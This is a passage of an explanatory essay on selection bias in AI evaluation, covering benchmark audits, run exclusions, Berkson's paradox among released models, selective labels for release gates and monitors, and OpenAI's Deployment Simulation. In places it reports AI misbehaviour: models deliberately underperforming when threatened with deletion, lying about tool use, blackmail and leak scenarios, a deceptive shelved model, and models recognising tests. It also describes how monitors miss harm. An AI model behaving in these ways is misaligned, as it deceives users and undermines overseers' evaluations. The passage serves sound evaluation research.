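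Reviewers could estimate the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark by checking a random sample of the unaudited ones. If they checked 50 and found faults in five, the estimate would be (82 + 0.1 × 362) / 500, or about 24%.

A sample of failures suited OpenAI's question, which was whether the remaining failures on the benchmark were the models' fault. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. However, some models do better than the problem descriptions should allow. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them used knowledge of later release notes.

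Removing the 82 problems and recalculating the scores would introduce a new bias. A model that solved 390 of the other 418 problems and 10 of the faulty ones would go from 80% to 93.3%. Part of that increase would be a fair correction, but any problems with overly lenient tests would remain, because nobody had looked for faults among the problems o3 solved consistently. When OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, it used an automated pipeline to review the dataset, including models' attempts and information about each task.

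### When to leave runs out

Evaluators can best justify dropping a run when it failed for a reason unrelated to the model, such as a missing file or a server failure. Even then, server failures are more likely to interrupt long runs, and difficult tasks tend to take longer, so dropping the interrupted runs tends to leave an easier mix of tasks. Repeating each run on the same task keeps the mix unchanged.

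The order of checks also affects the reported success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its runs, and a fifth of the successes and a fifth of the failures are invalid. An evaluator that checks for success first, and drops invalid runs only if they failed, will report a success rate of 55.6% instead of the 50% it would get by checking validity first. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests computer-using agents when information changes partway through a task, checked for success first in its earlier experiments and later re-analysed them with validity first.

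*EnvOS* also limits replacements of invalid runs to two in each experimental condition and six in each block of experiments. Without a limit, someone could keep finding reasons to rerun failures. Researchers still have some choice in how they define "invalid". In one block with only three replacements left, a different rule about screenshots would have made eight runs invalid.

Fixing the rules before seeing any results prevents evaluators from choosing whichever rule gives the result they want, but it doesn't make the rule suitable for every question. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of models that misbehave only in certain contexts, reports that its code removes off-task answers first, then incoherent ones, then those without an alignment score, which can include refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) keeps refusals when refusing is the right response, and drops them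 when an answer has to be compared with a reference. If a model gives 100 coherent answers, of which 60 are refusals and 10 are misaligned, its misalignment rate is 10% with refusals included, which is the risk per request, and 25% without them, which is the risk once the model agrees to answer.

Evaluators can make exclusions much less misleading by reporting how many runs they dropped, for each model and each reason. Readers can then calculate the success rate twice, counting all the dropped runs first as failures and then as successes. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra "solved every run it finished", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If GPT-6 Astra had also made 12 attempts and finished nine, its success rate could be anywhere from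 75% to 100%.

Another check is to repeat the analysis without the filter. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) tested machine translation only on documents that scored at least 20 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. One of the study's main figures was 31.8% with this filter and 31.1% in a new sample of 300 documents without it. The filter had little effect on that figure but raised the average BLEU score, and the paper recommends stating this bias.

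### A filter for noisy test cases

Evaluators sometimes have to drop cases where their measure makes no sense. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. In many of these tests, the researchers run each problem 30 times with an intervention meant to cause the misbehaviour and 30 times without it. For example, they might tell a model that it will be deleted if it shows advanced knowledge, to see whether it gives wrong answers on purpose. If the intervention has no effect, there is nothing for the monitor to detect.

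OpenAI originally kept every problem on which the behaviour was more common with the intervention. But chance alone produces such a difference on nearly half of the problems where the intervention does nothing. Requiring a large difference removes most of these, but the ones that remain have exaggerated effects, which is another case of the winner's curse. Guan and colleagues now split the runs:

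1. Randomly assign 18 of the 30 runs in each group to filtering and 12 to scoring.
2. Keep the problem if the difference in the filtering runs is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
3. Calculate the monitor's score from the scoring runs, but drop the problem if they show no positive difference.
4. Report a result only if at least 10% of the problems remain.

The second step greatly reduces the noise. Suppose the intervention has a large effect on 100 of 1,000 problems and no effect on the other 900, where the behaviour occurs half the time either way. The original rule would keep about 404 of the 900, so they would outnumber the real cases four to one. The new procedure would keep about 12 of the 900.

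However, the third step brings back some selection bias because it uses the scoring runs to decide which problems to keep. The 12 or so problems with no real effect would show an average difference of about 19 percentage points in those runs. This bias matters little when real effects are common and large, but it could matter when few problems have any effect. In that case, the 10% threshold provides some protection.

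The filter also favours problems on which the intervention has a large effect, so a good score does not show that the monitor would detect behaviour that the intervention only slightly encourages. This limit is reasonable if the report states it and gives the share of problems that pass the filter.

The new procedure changed one of OpenAI's findings. During a large training run, the monitor had seemed to get worse at detecting deliberate underperformance. From about step 600 onward, fewer than 10% of the problems remained after the new filter, so OpenAI no longer reports a score for those steps. The model had mostly stopped underperforming, and the apparent decline came from counting ordinary mistakes as deliberate ones.

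## Misleading correlations among released systems

A release gate screens out some models, which can distort how two qualities seem to be related across the models that remain. Someone who studies only released systems may find that more capable ones are less safe, or that a safety test barely predicts real behaviour, when neither is true of the candidates developers chose from.

### Berkson's paradox

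In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson pointed out that two unrelated diseases can seem related among hospital patients. A patient without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, which may be an inflamed gallbladder. Patients without diabetes therefore have gallbladder disease more often than people in general. A study inside the hospital can then find a negative link between the diseases even if neither affects the other, because both diseases lead to admission, which makes admission a collider.

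Release can do the same to capability and safety. Suppose that the two are independent across all candidates, and that a developer releases a candidate if their sum is high enough. A released model that is mediocre in one respect then has to be good in the other. If both qualities have normal distributions, the size of the effect follows in five steps:

1. Write x for capability and y for safety, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across candidates.
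2. Define the standardised sum T = (x + y)/√2 and the standardised difference U = (x − y)/√2. Both have a variance of 1, and they are independent of each other.
3. Release only the candidates with T above a cutoff t. This shrinks the variance of T from 1 to v. The variance of U stays at 1.
4. Since x = (T + U)/√2 and y = (T − U)/√2, each quality now has a variance of (v + 1)/2, and their covariance is (v − 1)/2.
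5. Divide the covariance by the variance. The correlation among released models is (v − 1)/(v + 1).

If T follows a standard normal distribution and the developer releases only models with T above t, then v = 1 + tλ − λ², where λ is the average T of the released models. If the developer releases the top half, v is 0.363 and the correlation is −0.47. If it releases only the top tenth, v is 0.169 and the correlation is −0.71.

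Other release rules give different results. The table also covers candidates whose capability and safety have a real correlation of +0.5.

| Release rule | Correlation among released models if the qualities are independent | The same if their real correlation is +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half by sum | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Top tenth by sum | −0.71 | −0.33 |
| Above average in at least one | −0.30 | +0.13 |
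| Above average in both | 0 | +0.27 |
| Top tenth by capability alone | 0 | +0.23 |

If a developer sets separate minimum standards for capability and safety, high capability cannot make up for poor safety. So if the two are independent before selection, they stay independent among released systems. The same holds if the developer selects only on capability. A false trade-off arises only when the release rule lets one quality compensate for the other. Such a rule can also hide or reverse a real positive correlation.

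The misleading correlation is weaker when other factors also influence the release decision. If unrelated factors such as running costs account for half of the variation in what the developer bases the decision on, releasing the top tenth of systems gives a correlation of −0.26 instead of −0.71.

In this example, making a released model more capable would not change its safety, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the correlation of −0.71 that training for capability damages safety. A buyer can still rely on the correlation when choosing among the released models, because the more capable ones are less safe on average. However, the released tenth of candidates averages 1.24 standard deviations above the typical candidate in both capability and safety.

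Outsiders rarely know which rule a developer uses to decide whether to release a system. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become better at complex tasks but more deceptive. This looks like the result of a separate minimum for safety, but a rule based on the sum of capability and safety scores would have led to the same decision if it gave safety enough weight.

### Why a useful gate can look useless

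Selecting on one test score weakens a real correlation between that score and something else, but it cannot create a correlation with something unrelated to the score. Psychologists call this weakening restriction of range. It is a familiar problem with entrance exams, because colleges see later grades only for the students they admitted.

Let ρ be the correlation between a test score and real performance among all candidates. Let u be the standard deviation of scores among the released models divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. The correlation among the released models is then

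r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

The formula holds because selecting on the score changes only how widely the scores vary. Each extra point on the test still goes with the same average gain in real performance, with the same scatter around that average. When the scores vary less, that scatter makes up a larger share of the remaining variation in performance.

Suppose a test correlates 0.8 with real performance among all candidates, and the developer releases the top tenth by score. Then u, the standard deviation of scores among released models divided by that among all candidates, is √0.169, or 0.41, and the correlation among released models is 0.48.

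The gate did a great deal of good, since the released models perform 1.4 standard deviations better than the average candidate. But an auditor who checks the gate on those models could easily dismiss it for lack of a significant link between the test and real performance. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares 15 models, puts the standard error of a rank correlation near zero at about 0.27 for a sample of that size, so a correlation of 0.48 is less than two standard errors from zero. If the developer published only that each model passed, the auditor could not calculate a correlation, because every released model would have the same result.

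A correction named after the psychologist Robert Thorndike turns the formula round:

ρ = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²).

Putting in 0.48 and 0.41 gives back 0.8. The correction assumes that real performance rises with the score along a straight line, with equal scatter at every level, but it does not require normal distributions. Nobody can check the assumption below the cutoff if the stopped candidates were never used. The analyst also has to know how widely scores varied among all candidates, which usually only the developer knows.

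The correction also assumes that the release decision used only that score, or that any other information it used was unrelated to real performance once the score is known. Suppose the developer ran a second, equally good test with independent errors and released the top tenth of models by the sum of the two scores. The first test would then correlate only 0.40 with real performance among released models, and the correction would raise this to 0.62 instead of 0.8.

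Whether to correct for selection depends on the question. The 0.8 figure describes how well the gate sorts candidates, but 0.48 is the relevant figure for a buyer who wants to know how much the score helps in choosing among the models on sale.

### Benchmark agreement depends on the models

Researchers often check a new benchmark by testing whether it ranks models in the same order as an established one. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied how this agreement depends on the models compared, using results up to January 2024 for more than 40 benchmarks and over 200 models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

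Benchmarks agreed less on models next to each other in the ranking than on models drawn at random, and the gap widened as the sets of models got smaller. Restriction of range would produce this pattern. Agreement was just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 in the middle of the ranking and about 0.3 at the top. The scores of the weakest models were the most spread out, which may be why benchmarks agreed on them most.

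These were public models the researchers had sorted by score, so the study shows the effect of narrowing the range rather than the effect of release. Perlitz and colleagues also name unreliable scores as a possible cause. If a benchmark cannot separate its top three models, other benchmarks cannot be expected to rank them the same way. This explanation overlaps with restriction of range, since random error matters more when the models are close in quality. A third possibility is that strong models specialise in different things. Splitting each benchmark into random halves would help to separate these explanations, because if a benchmark ranks close models by luck, its two halves will rank them differently.

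Samples can also cover too wide a range of models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its database. It warns that these estimates rest on few models, suffer from selection biases and depend heavily on the range of models tested. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order. A high correlation in such a sample is little help to someone choosing between two models released in the same month.

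Model size accounts for some of the correlation between task scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) measured correlations between the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after the analysis removed the part of each score that size could predict.

In one case, the correlation between two benchmarks changed sign depending on which models were included. *BenchScope* (2026) examined 188 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a selection that overrepresents well-known models. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, had a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was −0.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 among the 50 larger ones. Across a wide range of sizes, the paper gives a positive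 correlation of about 0.5.

Berkson's paradox would produce this pattern if models became well known by doing well on either test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, count 4,576 models on that leaderboard, so 188 is about 4% of them. By a rough calculation, if these were exactly the top 4% by the sum of the two scores, a correlation of 0.5 among all the models would fall to −0.44. To reach −0.64, the correlation among all of them would have to be about 0.27 or less. Being well known depends much less strictly on the two scores, so selection probably does not explain the whole result. Holding size roughly constant also removes one reason for the scores to rise together. The rest could reflect a real trade-off, for instance if training on mathematics crowds out other skills. *BenchScope* suggests that larger models have more capacity to cover both,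 which would fit the weaker correlation among them.

### Safety benchmarks and capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. Their title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They collected scores for 27 base models, which had only the initial training on text, and 26 chat models, and proceeded as follows:

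1. Put each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks in a table, and standardise each benchmark.
2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most (the first principal component). For the chat models it accounted for 70.8% of the variation. A model's value on this combination is its capability score.
3. Orient every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.
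4. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | +0.79 |
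| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | +0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks closely track capability. Selection on the sum of capability and safety could not have produced these high positive correlations, because it lowers correlations. The wide range of capability among the models did help raise them. The chat models' capability scores ran from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. If a group of leading models varied in capability only 41% as much as the whole sample, the ETHICS correlation would fall from 0.82 to about 0.51 by the range formula.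 A benchmark that mostly tracks capability across the whole market could therefore still give a buyer separate information about models of similar ability.

Berkson's paradox might explain only the negative correlations. If capability and resistance to flattery were independent, developers would have to release only about the top 16% of candidates, ranked by an equally weighted sum of the two, to produce a correlation of −0.67. That is hard to believe, particularly because the base models showed almost the same correlation (−0.66). Selection isn't needed to explain the WMDP correlation, since the benchmark's scoring treats correct answers as unsafe. The jailbreak correlations are weak enough that moderate selection could have produced them, but less capable models may also seem safe because they cannot carry out harmful requests.

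A later, larger study by Desai and colleagues had similar results. They tested 53 released chat models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of those in the main analysis. The open models had between 0.5 and 685 billion parameters. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly correlated with capability than with scores on other benchmarks of the same kind. The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, so a mixture of old and new models does not explain them.

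Models that refused more harmful requests in that study also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Selection could contribute to this pattern, because developers are unlikely to release a model that often accepts harmful requests and often refuses harmless ones. But the pattern could also arise without selection, because a model that is quicker to refuse will refuse more requests of both kinds. A developer could test this second explanation by making one model more cautious and checking whether it refuses more of both.

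How benchmarks are scored can also create a correlation between them. In the same data, whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge was a better predictor of their agreement than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

### Trade-offs that fade in larger samples

Small samples can produce a false trade-off even without selection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety tests for AI agents on models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in stored records, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those that more often recognised harmless records as harmless tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was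 at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative.

The researchers also compared models' capability, measured by two knowledge tests, with how often they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse among the original 21 (correlation −0.44), but the correlation was weaker among all 40 (−0.16) and about zero among the 19 added models alone (+0.07). The 95% interval for the change from −0.44 to −0.16 runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so chance could account for the change.

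Their comparison within companies bears more directly on release decisions. If each developer let capability make up for poor safety when deciding what to release, capability and safety should tend to be negatively correlated among its own models. Across the six organisations with at least four models each, the correlation averaged −0.14 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, and its sign varied between organisations. This is little evidence of a strong Berkson effect. It cannot rule one out, because each organisation had so few models and a real positive relation between capability and safety could be hiding the effect.

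The tests also exclude some models. AgentHarm needs a model that can use tools, and Wang and colleagues got results from only 19 of their 22 models. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of the remaining models can score well because they are incapable rather than cautious.

None of these studies compares released models with candidates that their developers held back, so none isolates the effect of release on the correlation between capability and safety. A developer could isolate it from its own records by calculating the correlation across every snapshot and variant it tested, and then again for those it released. It would need many candidates that had been given the same tests. With 15 independent candidates, the standard error of the correlation would be 0.27, too large to detect any but a very large difference.

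## Outcomes that are seen only for released systems

A developer may have test scores for the candidate systems it held back, but it has no record of how they would have behaved in use, because nobody used them. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Anyone testing an algorithm that predicts who will fail to return therefore has outcomes only for the defendants judges released.

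The problem is "pervasive beyond criminal justice", according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Banks, for example, see repayments only from people who got a loan. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) points out that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is meant to improve.

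With AI systems, the problem affects both whole models and individual conversations. A model that fails the release gate has no deployment record. Once a model is in use, a monitor (usually another model that checks conversations for signs of harm) often determines which conversations people review, so people may never see the ones it does not flag.

### What an incident record leaves open

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, releases 92 and withholds eight. Two of the released models cause serious incidents. A candidate is dangerous if it would cause a serious incident when released, and we assume people notice every such incident. These results are consistent with two very different release gates.

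| | Gate that stopped eight dangerous models | Gate that stopped eight harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no incident | 90 | 90 |
| Released, serious incident | 2 | 2 |
| Withheld, dangerous | 8 | 0 |
| Withheld, harmless | 0 | 8 |
| Dangerous share of all candidates | 10% | 2% |
| Share of dangerous candidates stopped | 80% | 0% |

The first gate is valuable and the second is worse than drawing lots, but the public record is the same in both cases. If q is the unknown share of withheld candidates that are dangerous, the share among all candidates is

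0.92 × (2/92) + 0.08 × q = 0.02 + 0.08q.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, between 2% and 10% of the candidates were dangerous. These bounds need no assumption about how the developer chose which candidates to release, and watching the released models for longer cannot narrow them. The gap between the bounds equals the share of candidates withheld, so a stricter gate widens it. A developer that released only 50 candidates and saw one incident could conclude only that between 1% and 51% were dangerous.

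It seems reasonable to assume that withheld candidates are at least as dangerous, on average, as released ones. This assumption raises the lower bound from 2% to 2.2% and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

### Weighting the cases that people did see

When some cases are more likely to be observed than others, an analyst can weight each observed case by the inverse of its probability of being observed. Suppose reviewers read 20% of 1,000 long conversations and 2% of 9,000 short ones. They find 20 faults in the 200 long conversations and nine in the 180 short ones, a raw rate of 7.6%. Each long conversation they read represents five, and each short one represents 50, so the weighted estimate is (20 × 5 + 9 × 50) / 10,000, or 5.5%.

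Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, tested this method, called inverse probability weighting, in simulations of a medical prediction model that was right 75% of the time. The model seemed to be right only 63% of the time when hard cases were more likely to have a recorded outcome, and 85% when easy cases were. Weighting brought both figures back to 75%, but with wider intervals.

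Selection on the outcome itself caused a different error. When negative outcomes were twice as likely as positive ones to be recorded, measured accuracy stayed at 75%, but the share of positive predictions that were correct appeared to be 61% instead of 75%. Weighting fixed this too, but only because Corbin and colleagues had set the chances of selection, which an analyst normally has to estimate.

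The estimates can go wrong when the people who choose the cases respond to something that the data do not record. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) use the example of police searches. Officers search people whose behaviour looks suspicious, but the records omit that behaviour, so an algorithm trained on the searches will overestimate how often people in general carry contraband. Assuming that everyone the police did not search was carrying nothing avoids that error but introduces another, because the algorithm then learns whom the police search as well as who carries contraband.

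Some outcomes may also have no chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is common when the deciders are trying to predict the outcome. If every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to reweight. The paper proposes assuming that experts are right about the cases they consistently reject. For a release gate, that would mean assuming that all eight withheld models were dangerous, when the analyst wanted to find out whether they were.

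### A random sample of the rest

Weighting works best when the analyst controls the chance that an outcome is observed, and a small amount of deliberate randomness is enough to give that control. Corbin and colleagues showed this with three models that predict the results of hospital blood tests. To spare patients unnecessary tests, the models were meant to alert doctors whenever a result was highly predictable. A doctor who follows the alert cancels the test, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The remaining tests are those with less predictable results. In simulations based on 10,000 test orders for each model, the models' measured ability to separate normal from abnormal results fell by up to 20% although the models had not changed, so a hospital might well scrap a tool that was working as intended.

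Their remedy is to withhold a random 5% of the alerts. Doctors order those tests as usual, and each result counts 20 times in the estimate. If a doctor ignores an alert and orders the test anyway, the analyst discards the result, because the doctor may have had a reason that is not in the records. The weighted estimates matched the models' real performance on average at every alert threshold. They became less precise as the share of withheld alerts shrank, because they then depended on a few heavily weighted results.

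Suppose a developer's monitor flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers find that 400 of those are harmful. Without looking at the other 990,000, the developer can't tell whether the monitor catches nearly all harmful conversations or hardly any. The usual shortcuts give very different totals. If the developer treats every unflagged conversation as harmless, the total is 400 harmful conversations, but if it assumes that unflagged conversations are harmful at the same rate as flagged ones, the total is 40,000.

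Suppose reviewers also read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find three harmful ones. Each represents 330 conversations, so the monitor missed an estimated 990 harmful conversations and caught 400 of 1,390, or 29%. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, the 95% interval runs from about 200 to 2,900 missed conversations, and the share caught could be from 12% to 66%. We would still know far more than before, and the estimate depends only on the sample being random and the reviewers being right.

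The random sample matters even more if the developer retrains the monitor on its reviewers' verdicts, because the monitor's own scores then determine which outcomes it can learn from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models this situation by assuming that people see the outcome only if the score reaches a threshold. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender that retrains its model on the loans it approves. The initial data contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants, and the lender rejected everyone in that group for the whole simulation.

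The lender could not have seen the problem in its own figures. Chien and colleagues measured how often each model would rank a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. On the data the lender had collected, the figure was 81.1%, slightly better than the 79.5% for a lender that started with representative data. Among all applicants, it was 66.0%, compared with 75.6% for the other lender. A monitor that has never learned to recognise some kind of harm could look equally good on the conversations it flags.

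### Modelling the decision, or comparing deciders

Economists have a way to correct for unrecorded reasons behind a decision when nothing was randomised. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) places selective labels among "endogenous" selection problems, in which unrecorded factors affect both the decision and the outcome. The classic treatment is James Heckman's selection model. In a version for yes-or-no outcomes, a developer releases a candidate if g + u > 0, and the candidate is dangerous if h + v < 0. The recorded facts about the candidate determine g and h, while u and v represent everything else and have standard normal distributions with correlation ρ. If the developer knows something about a candidate's safety that isn't recorded, ρ is positive.

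For the 100 candidates, the same record of 92 releases and two incidents fits every value of ρ, but the estimated share of dangerous candidates changes:

| Correlation ρ | Estimated dangerous share of all candidates | Dangerous models among the eight withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 3.3 |

When the outcome is a number instead of a yes or no, its average among released candidates differs from the average among all similar candidates by ρσφ(g)/Φ(g). Here σ is the standard deviation of the unrecorded part of the outcome, φ is the normal density and Φ is the normal probability used earlier. Heckman's method estimates g from the release decisions, calculates φ(g)/Φ(g) for each released candidate and includes it in the regression for the outcome. The coefficient on that term estimates ρσ.

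To estimate ρ credibly, the analyst needs a variable that affects a model's chance of release but not how dangerous it is. A temporary shortage of computing capacity might qualify. If the developer releases more models when capacity is plentiful, and those extra models cause more incidents than the others, the developer had been holding back more dangerous models during shortages. Without such a variable, the estimate of ρ depends almost entirely on the assumption of normal distributions, which nobody can check for the withheld models.

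Differences between decision-makers can serve the same purpose. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 70 of another 100, and seven of those 70 fail to return. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 that the algorithm rates riskiest, and counts failures among the remaining 70. If there are five, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The analyst doesn't have to guess what a detained person would have done, because the lenient judge released all 70.

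The comparison is fair only if the two judges get similar defendants, as they do when courts assign cases roughly at random. It also covers only the outcome that the algorithm predicts, while a judge may care about other outcomes, such as violent crime. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects the decision but does not directly affect the outcome.

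AI developers could set up such a comparison for monitors that stop conversations. Suppose that a company randomly sends 10,000 conversations to each of two monitors. The lenient one stops 100 and lets 30 harmful conversations through, while the strict one stops 500 and lets 10 harmful ones through. If the strict monitor stops everything that the lenient one would, the 400 extra conversations it stops include about 20 harmful ones. From the strict monitor's record alone, the company could conclude only that between 0.1% and 5.1% of conversations are harmful. The lenient monitor's record narrows that range to between 0.3% and 1.3%. The company still can't tell how many of the 100 conversations that both monitors would stop are harmful.

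Release gates don't allow such a comparison because each laboratory judges its own models. A lenient laboratory's incident rate may differ from a strict one's simply because their models differ.

### Why developers cannot release models at random

Randomisation would solve the problem for models too, but the possible harm is greater. When a hospital withholds an alert at random, a patient may have an unnecessary blood test. When a company reads a random unflagged conversation, it uses a reviewer's time and intrudes on the user's privacy. A developer that randomly released models its gate had stopped would expose people, most of whom never agreed to take part, to a danger it had reason to expect. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot take it back. Chien and colleagues consider random approval potentially unethical even for loans and jobs, since a borrower who cannot repay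 ends up with worse credit.

Releasing withheld models at random would also teach the developer little. If each of eight withheld models had a 5% chance of release, the developer would release none of them about two times in three. Developers instead have to look for outcomes that resemble those of a full release.

A limited release gives the model to a few customers under close supervision. If they have 10,000 conversations without a serious incident, the rate among conversations like theirs is probably below 0.03%. But the developer picked those customers, often because it trusts them, so the figure does not apply to the public. Testing on a system with no connection to the outside world shows what a model does when it has the chance to cause harm. It is the only one of these options suitable for the most dangerous candidates, though the model may detect that the setting is artificial.

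A developer can also replay old conversations with the candidate, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-5.5. No user ever sees the new answers.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
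2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for the automated grader, and measure how often each kind occurs. This is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

They tried it on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, ranging from hateful content to lying about tool use. The table compares the forecast and actual rates for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

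| Category | Previous model's rate in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
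| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for this model. The median error across the releases studied was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

Comparing the method with two simpler forecasts shows how much it adds. One forecast uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the forecast from Challenging Prompts did so in seven. OpenAI selected these prompts because they had caused misbehavior, so they are a poor guide to how often it occurs.

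The other simple forecast is that nothing will change. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but the simulation's average score across all categories was slightly worse, so Williams and colleagues' main preregistered hypothesis failed. The simulation did better where rates changed a lot, and beat the no-change forecast in eight of 11 such categories. Those categories matter most to a release decision, although nobody knows beforehand which they will be.

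Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made after its release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a second set on April 20, a day before they looked at the outcomes. After seeing the results, they corrected errors in the baselines. They therefore say that the comparison with the difficult prompts, which favoured the simulation, does not count as confirmation.

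### Old conversations and new behaviour

Replay uses conversations that people had with an earlier model, but users may bring different requests to the new one. To measure the effect of this difference, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. The gap between the two sets of answers comes from the difference in conversations. Any gap between GPT-5.4's answers to its own conversations and its record in real deployment comes from an imperfect simulation.

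The imperfect simulation caused the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Selecting conversations from an earlier model therefore caused only moderate error here, and better engineering can reduce the error from simulation. These findings apply to successive models in one series that are used for similar things. If a new model attracts different users or can do things that its predecessor could not, old conversations may contain none of the requests that matter.

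The simulation largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of those in ordinary tests.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Oversampling risky conversations and weighting the results to correct for it could help, but not if the failure depends on an ability that no earlier conversation required.

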